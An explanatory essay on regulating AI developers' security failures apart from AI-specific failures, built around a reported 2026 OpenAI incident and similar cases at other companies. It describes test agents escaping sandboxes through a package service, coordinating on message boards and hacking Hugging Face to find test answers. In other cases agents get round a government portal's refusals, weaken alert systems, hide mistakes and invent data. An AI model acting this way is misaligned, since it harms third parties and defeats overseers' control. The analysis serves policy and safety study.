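# Should security failures at AI developers be regulated separately from risks specific to AI systems?

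## What is the difference between a company's security failure and a failure specific to AI?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the closed computing environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Did this happen because the environment was badly built or because the models behaved badly?

Regulators need an answer because the two diagnoses point to different laws. If the break-in was mostly carelessness with dangerous equipment, the laws that already govern other careless companies may be enough. If the model completed its task by means nobody intended, the problem is newer, and security rules may do little about it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. He took the incident as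 a wake-up call about both loss of control over AI systems and the companies' own security.

An organisational security failure is harm caused by a company's poor isolation, monitoring, staffing or response, whatever system it was handling. A hospital that leaves patient records on an open server has had such a failure, even if it uses no AI. An AI-specific failure is harm caused by how an AI system behaves, for instance when it pursues a task by means its developer did not intend. Both definitions concern causes and leave open who should answer for the harm, since the company that houses a model has usually trained it too.

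### The companies, the models and the tests

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such firms and that their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Some of their models are internal-only, meaning the developer runs them for research or its own work and has not released them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model was the main driver of the July break-in. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and may take many steps without a person approving each one.

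Developers run evaluations to test what their models can do or tend to do. They usually run the riskier evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. The sandbox is one part of containment, meaning all the measures that keep a model's actions within set limits. Containment also includes access rights, monitoring and the means of shutting the model down.

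Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer or user intended. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a propensity, so a model can be misaligned for months before anything happens. One form it takes is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task in a way the task's designer did not intend, like a pupil who steals the answer sheet. *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* (Small, 2026) reported that OpenAI used the term for its models' behavior when they went online to look for the test's answers. Reward hacking doesn't require anything like malice. A score is only a stand-in for what the designer wanted, and a system trained to raise the score may raise it some other way. The person who set the task can therefore share the fault.

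### Why developers test with safeguards reduced

AI models sold to the public have safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests. Developers deliberately weaken these safeguards in some evaluations. OpenAI said the models in the Hugging Face incident were running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that a developer who wants to know how a model might be misused has to find out whether it can perform a given malicious task and, if so, how well. The developer can't learn either from a model that refuses the task. Hoffmann also notes that people still get around refusals with carefully worded prompts, even after extensive safety testing, so a developer that tested only the version that refuses would underestimate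 what a determined criminal could get it to do.

The sandbox is therefore the main safeguard during testing, when the model itself is least restrained. OpenAI has tried to measure the difference. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, quoted its finding that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when the models run with the software and standing instructions of the consumer ChatGPT product. That is the company's own figure, and "can" suggests the favourable end of a range. Even so, a model's good conduct with the public is poor evidence of how it will behave in a test.

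### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

"Security" at an AI developer can mean inward security, which protects the developer's models and data from thieves and intruders, or containment, which protects everyone else from what the model does. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two in their glossary. They define the security of an AI system as its resilience to interference such as cyberattacks or leaks, and sandboxing as restricting the system's ability to affect the outside world.

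Stopping thieves and containing a model take different measures because the adversary is different. A developer guards against thieves by vetting its staff, restricting who can copy a model's files and protecting its research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a foreign power that steals a valuable training method and an insider who sabotages safety-critical systems, neither of which involves a model's behavior. To contain a model, the developer has to assume that the threat is a program already inside its systems, with computing power, tools and a task to finish. The developer therefore cuts connections that the test doesn't need, monitors the model and makes sure that someone can stop it quickly.

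A company can keep its models' files well protected from theft and still run evaluations in an environment with a route to the internet. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Preventing theft and containing models do overlap, since a well-divided network hampers both an intruder and an escaping model, and a stolen model is also outside its owner's containment. But a law that only required developers to protect their models from theft would not stop them from running evaluations with a route to the internet.

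Repairing a model is different from improving a company's security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists the company's remedies under separate headings. Network protections, confined execution and stronger incident response would improve the company's practice with any hazardous software. Changes to training and alignment audits are meant to alter what the models tend to do. Monitoring the models' written reasoning falls between the two, because the company takes the precaution, but it only makes sense for a system that reasons in writing.

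### Sorting incidents by cause

Hoffmann offers the most developed existing classification of how AI causes harm. She drew it from incidents in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported cases, and it has six mechanisms. Three involve someone who means harm:

- harm by design, where the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose
- misuse, where a user turns it to harm against the developer's intentions
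- attacks on AI systems, where the harm follows from a cyberattack on the system

The others are unintentional:

- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias
- failures of human oversight, where the people supervising a system miss its mistakes or don't overrule them
- integration harm, where a system works as designed but does damage in the setting where someone has put it

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. That figure is weak evidence about sandbox escapes, because the database relies on press reports and the classification traces a chain of events that begins when someone deploys a system. A model under test has not been deployed in the ordinary sense. An escape would probably count as an AI failure and perhaps also as a failure of oversight, but the classification has no category for a developer that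 built its sandbox badly. Hoffmann's observation that several mechanisms can operate in one incident is more useful here, because it means that finding a fault in the model does not rule out fault by the company.

A causal test does better than a list of types. It takes the harm that happened and changes one thing at a time:

- Would the harm have occurred with competent company practice and the same model?
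- Would it have occurred with the same practice and a model that respected its limits?

"Practice" here covers isolation, monitoring, staffing and response. It excludes training, because otherwise every defect in a model would count as a defect in the company and the distinction would disappear. Four combinations of answers are possible.

| Competent practice, same model | Same practice, model that respects its limits | Diagnosis |
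|---|---|---|
| No harm | Harm | Organisational security failure |
| Harm | No harm | AI-specific failure |
| No harm | No harm | Both failures were necessary |
| Harm | Harm | Neither failure was necessary |

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a list of the company's own servers to probe for weaknesses, but mistypes an address and includes a haulage firm's server by mistake. The agent probes exactly the servers on the list and knocks the haulage firm offline. A model that kept strictly to its limits would have done the same, and a colleague checking the list would have prevented it. This is an organisational security failure, even though an AI did the damage.

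Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a competent company would take. An agent told to speed up a program finds a flaw in the isolation software that no engineer knew about, escapes through it and uses a university's computers without permission. This failure is specific to AI because no known security practice would have stopped the agent, and it would have done no harm if it had stayed in its isolated environment.

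An incident can involve both kinds of failure. For example, someone might forget to close a network connection when a project ends. Months later, an AI agent working through a hard exam finds the connection, uses it to reach another company's server and copies the answers. The agent could do this only because the connection was left open and the model did not respect its limits.

The last row of the table covers two different situations. In the first, an agent might send a few permitted requests to a public weather service, which then collapses because of its own defect. Neither the developer nor the model failed. In the second, an agent might break out through an unknown flaw and wipe a partner's files an hour before the developer's faulty backup program would have wiped them anyway. Each failure was enough to destroy the files, so repairing only one would not have saved them. One can tell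 the two situations apart by imagining both repairs made at once. The weather service would still collapse, but the partner would keep its files.

At first sight, the Hugging Face break-in seems to have required both kinds of failure. OpenAI says that the models took actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. On the company's side, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

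The test's result depends on what "competent" means. Lawyers speak of the standard of care, the level of precaution the law expects of a reasonable person or company in the circumstances. Khlaaf, who used to audit systems of the kind found in nuclear plants, says that those plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet and that technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe. A great many escapes would count as organisational failures by the nuclear standard, but far fewer would by the standard of what AI companies usually do. Hoffmann finds the same ambiguity in AI failures generally, which may happen because the known precautions don't yet work well enough or because companies don't apply them.

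If a company's decision to weaken a model's refusals counts as company practice, then some of the model's bad behaviour becomes the company's doing. It seems better to treat the weakened refusals as fixed, because an evaluation with full refusals would not measure what it was meant to measure. The company should then be judged on whether its containment was strong enough for a model with weakened refusals.

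If both a security failure and an AI-specific failure were necessary for the harm, neither was the real cause more than the other, because fixing either would have prevented the harm. The argument over rules is then about which fix is more reliable, what each costs, and whether anyone outside the company can tell that it has been made.

### Three kinds of rule

An entity-based rule regulates a company and its practices as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards broadly capable AI.

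A model-based rule attaches duties to a particular model, usually based on its capabilities or the computing power used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons for such a threshold: training computation tracks capability fairly closely within a given type of model, it is relatively easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts small firms. But thresholds can become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that thresholds set before "reasoning" models arrived would have missed those models, which gain much of their ability from later stages of training, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

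A management-based rule requires a company to plan for its own hazards, follow the plan and submit to checks, but lets the company choose the measures. *Management-Based Regulation*, the article that named the approach, contrasts it with rules that specify a technology or a result. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based rules for AI because the systems vary and change too much for a regulator to write one set of instructions. They would impose stricter duties where the possible harm is greater, as regulators of some other hazardous industries do.

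These kinds of rule can be combined, because "entity-based" and "model-based" describe what triggers a rule and what it covers, while "management-based" describes what the company then has to do. For example, a statute could single out large developers and require each to write and follow a containment plan. An entity-based rule could also go beyond organisational failures and require a developer to test its models for misalignment. Model-based rules have more trouble covering organisational failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that directives about the handling of models do nothing about a stolen secret or a quietly abolished oversight committee.

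### When a separate rule is justified

A separate rule for organisational security failures at AI developers has to pass four tests:

1. Existing law leaves the harm uncovered.
2. The precautions needed differ from ordinary good security.
3. An outsider can check whether the company complies.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

Booth wrote in July 2026 that no laws governed the security of internal deployments. Most industries have no statute covering their particular kind of carelessness, but general law may still hold companies liable for it, so the lack of a specific law does not settle whether AI developers can be held liable.

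Coglianese and Crum propose asking whether an AI tool introduces a new risk that would merit managing, and a similar test can distinguish AI-specific failures from ordinary security failures. Ordinary security mostly assumes that a company's own software won't try to escape. But laboratories that study computer viruses have long handled programs that do harm if they escape, so the case for treating AI failures as different has to rest on something more specific, such as an agent's ability to improvise.

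The clearest advantage of rules about company practice is probably that compliance is easier to check. An inspector can establish whether a network connection was open or how long an alert went unanswered. It is much harder to establish whether a model will respect its limits, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Inspections can still miss problems when a company has an excellent written plan but doesn't follow it at night.

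Besides adding to what developers spend on compliance, a rule can reduce what the public learns about what AI models can do. If it makes dangerous-capability evaluations slow or legally risky, developers may run fewer of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar worry about laws that apply only once a developer has found a dangerous property in its model, since these give developers a reason not to look for one.

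## What happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of them may have no solution.

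OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct access to the internet. But agents often need extra software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet and kept copies. The agents escaped the sandboxes through this service in May and again in July.

Almost everything the public knows about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the models behaved in July as outside researchers, but they did not set out to confirm OpenAI's claims about itself. The account below separates the human decisions from the agents' actions.

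| Date | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | OpenAI sets some tasks that agents cannot finish without internet access. A team notices agents using a message board and going online. | Blocked agents try other routes, leave messages for each other and reach the internet. |
| 26–27 June | Staff trace an alert to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop. | Agents take administrator rights over the package service. |
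| 4–7 July | Responders discover the takeover, close particular routes, rebuild the service and restart the evaluations. | The volume of agent activity knocks the service offline. |
| 8–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI notices the break-in. | Agents get back online and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown AI agents. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack touched its data. | Agents work on getting further into OpenAI's own networks. |
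| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates an alert, stops the evaluation, finds that its own models attacked Hugging Face and says so publicly. | Agents take administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts the models down in stages. | None reported. |

The causal test has two questions, one about the company's practice and one about the model. The second is easier to answer at nearly every step because OpenAI has published much of its agents' written reasoning but almost none of its staff's.

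### May: blocked agents and a team that noticed

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI says it never meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the files through the package service and failed, but left a file there in the process. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload a copy. The next day, other agents came across notes like this and started adding their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

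The agents created the board without breaking into anything, because the shared login OpenAI had given them to fetch packages also let them leave files where others could read them. By 26 May, however, agents had exploited a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board.

On the same day, agents in unrelated research, which did have limited web access, found six publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face and used them to set up a repository and a relay on its site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. Still, its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before anyone at either company raised an alarm about it.

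A model that respected its limits would have reported that it couldn't do the task. It's harder to say whether competent practice would have kept the agents apart. OpenAI could have given each agent its own login, but that probably wouldn't have been enough. After OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in July, the agents built a second message board that didn't depend on it. A package service that hid each user's activity from the others might have been enough.

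Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told, or whether it had the authority to stop a training run. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the team failed to report the problem or reported it to someone who did nothing.

OpenAI says the model behind most of the July attack was trained while the message board and the internet connection were available. It later found that in one of the training runs that went into this model, agents probed the systems around them, and shared data they weren't supposed to, more and more often. Some agents earned rewards for work they had done this way, which can reinforce the behavior.

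This is a problem for the causal test, which changes the company's practice while holding the model fixed. If OpenAI had stopped and repaired the training run in late May, it might have had a different model in July. The failure to act on the team's observation was organisational, and the habits the model went on learning are AI-specific, but the two are connected. A regulator who investigated only the July break-in would miss that.

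### 27 June to 7 July: the alert and the restart

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service and created an account to preserve their access. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

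Because ExploitGym is a hacking test, staff could have innocently taken a security alarm as a sign that the run was working. But the alarm concerned OpenAI's own research network, which the agents were not supposed to attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no employee reasoning. That omission matters most here, because nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the staff misunderstood what they saw or understood it and accepted the risk.

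If the staff had stopped the June run, they would have cut short the week in which agents controlled the package service, and probably prevented the outage that followed. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and got out through a different flaw. Stopping the June run would have protected Hugging Face only if it had also led OpenAI to investigate the message board properly, and there is no way to know whether it would have.

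Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the package service and took it down. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and software that let the agents run their own commands, which amounted to an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then removed the shared login from new work, blocked the routes the agents had used and restricted the requests agents could make to the service. According to OpenAI's table of events, a rebuilt version was running less than six hours after responders opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the package service's software, and on 7 July it resumed its cyber evaluations.

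The restart is the human decision most closely tied to the break-in, because the attack came from runs launched after it. In OpenAI's favour, the company had tested its sandbox, and the flaws the agents exploited next were previously unknown.

But a careful company can expect another flaw without knowing what it will be. The agents had just taken over the package service that linked their sandboxes to the outside world, and OpenAI reconnected them to a rebuilt copy of it. When OpenAI finally understood what had happened, on 20 July, it first blocked all outgoing connections from this environment and later removed the package service. It could have taken either measure on 5 July, though both would have slowed its research.

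On the public evidence, the restart looks like an organisational failure. This conclusion is provisional because OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what they knew about the previous two months. The harm also depended on the model's behaviour. If the agents had stuck to their tasks, OpenAI could have restarted the evaluations with the same weak containment without harming another company.

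### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. They set up a new message board the same day. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that eventually used it and about 700 that joined the attack. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

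Some of OpenAI's barriers worked for a while. On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to go online, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The controls worked as designed, but they left open a route through the package service, which the agent then used.

Once online, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Hugging Face came to believe that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, according to its summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on one of the company's production servers, which run its live service. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level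 access across several groups of machines.

We don't know whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules. OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so we can't check whether anyone told them to leave other companies alone or whether OpenAI relied on the sandbox to stop them.

The agents' written reasoning is still fairly damning. In the blog post that accompanied its report, OpenAI quotes one agent describing the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A third agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent carried on as if someone in charge had approved, although no human had.

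Some agents refused to take part. One of them saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face and called it "clearly unethical". The agents that refused were in the same environment as the others, with the same weak containment, and saw the same opportunity. Their refusals are about as close as the incident comes to a test of whether a model that respected its limits would have done the damage under the same company practice. If all the agents had refused, there would have been no attack.

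The question about the company is harder and depends largely on monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used this on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. An OpenAI employee had similarly told Booth in July that models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

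Strangely, the company was watching models with their safeguards on more closely than models with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Even if that is optimistic, a competent company would surely have watched its most dangerous tests at least as carefully as its everyday coding. The people on call might not have acted on a warning, given what happened on 27 June.

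Hugging Face also had security weaknesses. It later fixed two flaws in how it processed datasets, and the credentials that the agents used had been publicly exposed. The causal test leaves out these weaknesses because it is about the developer. They were probably necessary for the harm too, but any capable intruder might have found them, and OpenAI's agents still had no permission to use them.

### How much the agents reached

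The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. They changed code in one private repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never reached a live product.

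Some of the data belonged to other people. One agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file held material for a different hacking test. Another agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and the software it distributes was clean.

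During the incident, OpenAI's models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service, according to a 28 July update to the company's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. An agent also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

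OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. Its internal research systems were affected, as became clear on 19 July.

Two models took part. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product, although it was running with reduced safeguards in these tests. Its agents copied one of the attacks on Hugging Face's servers and read some private data, but the other model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI's original statement of 21 July called that second model a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later, OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release.

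The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, so rules that take effect when a company releases a model would not have applied to it.

### 16 to 29 July: discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It had traced more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they were using. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents had left Hugging Face's systems about four days earlier, but nobody at OpenAI had yet connected them with the attack.

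Meanwhile, the agents were still active inside OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. According to OpenAI's timeline, much of the worst internal damage happened between those two times. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and over the next two hours they took control of machines in a research cluster.

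The causal test gives a clearer result than usual for this step. The agents were not allowed in those systems, so a model that respected its limits would have done no harm. Faster staff would also have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. If they had followed that rule on 19 July and treated the alert as severe, they would have paused the evaluation about two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI does not explain the delay. Responders may have needed the time to find out which of many runs was responsible, and OpenAI is now building tools to identify and halt evaluations quickly.

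On 20 July, OpenAI realised, partly by luck, that its incident and Hugging Face's were the same one. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

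Cleaning up took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models had stopped, and had locked away the files containing the trained models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found one more version from the same family still handling a little traffic, and shut that down too.

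OpenAI mentions no harm from these last few days. But nine days passed between the discovery and the last known shutdown, even though the company was by then giving the problem its full attention. A developer can only shut down the copies it can find, so it has to keep good records, as it would with any dangerous software.

### What OpenAI says it missed

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In the technical report, it writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the blog post, it writes that they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed to the incident. "Should have" comes close to conceding that the company fell below a standard, while "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible. Both statements are softened by the appeal to hindsight.

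The company also says that when it dealt with the 5 July compromise, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. If so, they made their decisions without information that others at the company already had. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June.

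A company in any industry can fail to pass a warning upwards, but part of the problem here was recognising the warning. A security engineer might see odd files on an internal package service as clutter or minor misuse, while a researcher who studies misalignment would have been more alarmed, because agents that were supposed to be isolated had found each other and started to cooperate. OpenAI observes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. To be competently staffed, an AI developer may therefore need people who understand what agents do, either on call or close to those who are, and an ordinary security team might not include any.

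### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's plan to prevent another such incident has four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

To improve security and containment, OpenAI is cutting research systems off from the internet more thoroughly. High-risk work cannot have even an indirect connection, except through a restricted service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific purposes. Model-written code that OpenAI considers high-risk or untrusted must run in a separate virtual machine behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw should not be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services like the one through which the agents escaped.

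OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack these defences continually and find the gaps. That seems sensible, since the agents found several gaps that people had missed, but it means capable models will do more hacking inside the company, and those models will also need to be contained.

For monitoring, OpenAI extended the software that reads models' reasoning. It now requires this monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, the company's next flagship at the time, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI aims to have the system notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

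The new 30-minute rule also requires staff to stop an evaluation unless they can establish that the alarm is false. On 27 June the evaluation kept running because the people on call saw no need to stop it. The alarm was real, so the new rule would have required them to stop. The pause still depends on people, but OpenAI says it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

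The alignment work targets the behaviours that began in May. OpenAI is training models to recognise when a task is broken and to ask for help or stop, where earlier models would have kept looking for a workaround. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents without authority over them. The company will set thresholds for bad behaviour during training, beyond which it must intervene. It will also run alignment evaluations on models it never plans to release, which would have included the prototype. None of these measures existed in time to be tested on a model facing an unsolvable task.

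The incident-response part of OpenAI's plan deals with the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. OpenAI is drawing up a severity scale for signs of misalignment, including unauthorised coordination between agents, with a required response at each level. It will specify which teams must take part and who has the authority to pause an activity, notify affected companies and approve a restart. As of 26 August, much of this was still in development. The plan's reviewers are OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, which consists of senior staff, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

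## Do other incidents show the same mixture, and who decides how they are classified?

Most of the other incidents that came to light in 2026 also involved both a company's mistake and a model doing something nobody had asked for, though the balance between the two varies considerably. The last row of the table is a contrasting case, a leak in which no model played a part.

| Incident | Company practice | Model behaviour | Harm |
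|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three evaluations from April onwards (disclosed 30 July) | A miscommunication left test environments open to the internet | Models attacked real organisations, and one stopped when it realised | Intrusions at three organisations, and malicious code that outsiders downloaded |
| Meta, evaluation with a contractor | The contractor misconfigured the test | A model reached another company's systems | Unauthorised access |
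| OpenAI, Australian government sites in June (disclosed in September) | The model ran without full safeguards, and OpenAI told Australia late | The model got round a portal that kept refusing it | Access to internal files and credentials, but no known access to medical records |
| OpenAI, German wiki (exposed 4 September) | Agents could write to outside websites | Agents used the wiki as a message board | About 17,000 posts on someone else's site |
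| OpenAI, six reports (16 September) | Weak controls, and months between discovery and disclosure | Models hid mistakes, invented data, used an exposed key and shared files without permission | Little known harm outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, internal monitoring (20 October) | Agents had enough access to change the alert system | Agents weakened it and turned off alerts | None listed outside OpenAI |
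| Moltbook, early 2026 | The company left login credentials exposed | None | Strangers could have used the credentials |

The leak at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is easier to classify than the other cases. The company itself exposed the credentials, as a bank or a dating site might. Competent security practice would have prevented the leak, but changing a model would not have. A newspaper could still fairly call it an AI incident because the site is for AI agents.

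### An open connection and a shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosures in July prompted Anthropic to check its own past evaluations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic found that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, the earliest in April. One model tried to access money it had no permission to use and also planted malicious code in a repository of shared software.

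Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a miscommunication had left Claude's environments with full internet access in 141,006 runs. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox.

The models were taking a hacking test and at first mistook the real companies for part of it. An agent that attacks what it reasonably believes to be its assigned target is still within its limits, like the agent that knocks out a haulage firm because an engineer mistyped an address. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real. The other two continued, and Mowshowitz thinks this was probably because they rationalised away the signs. Outsiders downloaded the malicious package 15 times.

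All three models had the same open connection, so Anthropic's mistake can't explain why one stopped and two did not. A wrong setting also went uncorrected through 141,006 runs, which nothing about the models can explain. Most of the damage in the two intrusions that continued required both Anthropic's mistake and the model's failure to stop. The third intrusion looks like an almost purely organisational failure, unless the model should have noticed sooner.

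Mowshowitz considers the alignment failure the important one. He argues that a model fails when it attacks something it should recognize as real, whether or not the attack succeeds. That is a good reason to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. But the open connection was still a failure, since a single check before the first run might have caught it.

One of Meta's models reached another company's systems through a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The firm was Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Google also had an incident in a test conducted with Irregular.

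Meta and Google train their models separately, but both relied on the same firm to run the test, which suggests that company practice was a factor. A developer that hires a contractor is still responsible, because choosing a testing firm and checking its set-up are part of containing the model.

However, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported incidents like OpenAI's, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. These companies have different staff and networks, so one firm's carelessness can't account for all of the incidents. A more likely explanation is something common to how developers now train capable agents, such as rewarding them for finishing hard tasks.

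This inference is weaker than it looks because the developers may also share bad habits. Mowshowitz complains that, by a naive outsider's standards, everyone in the industry is bad at containment. If so, similar incidents at several companies could reflect similar models, similar carelessness or both. The incidents do rule out the idea that OpenAI simply trained one unusually bad model.

### Australia: a statistics task that became a break-in

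In June, an internal-only OpenAI model had to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The exercise trains models to answer questions from published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model tried a portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

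Lupa.cz's *AI agent OpenAI pronikl k neveřejným datům na vládním webu* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account. The portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests on 18 June, but the agent found a way round the refusals and, as Albanese put it, did not take no for an answer. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files to the system. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

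OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies, but none of it was as serious:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool and got back technical settings and logs as well as statistics.
- At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
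- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. What they downloaded appears to have been public anyway.

On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed a hack into another Australian government agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

The Medicare case differs from the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's tests because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so a hacking test that got out of hand can't explain its conduct. Competent practice is also harder to define here, because the task called for published material from the web and OpenAI couldn't have cut the agent off from the web without providing a substitute. It could have supplied stored copies of web pages, as it now plans to do for high-risk work, or monitored the agent closely enough to stop it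 after the first few refusals. A model that respected its limits would have reported that it could not find the figure. The incident probably required both failures again, but the model's part is larger than in the Anthropic cases.

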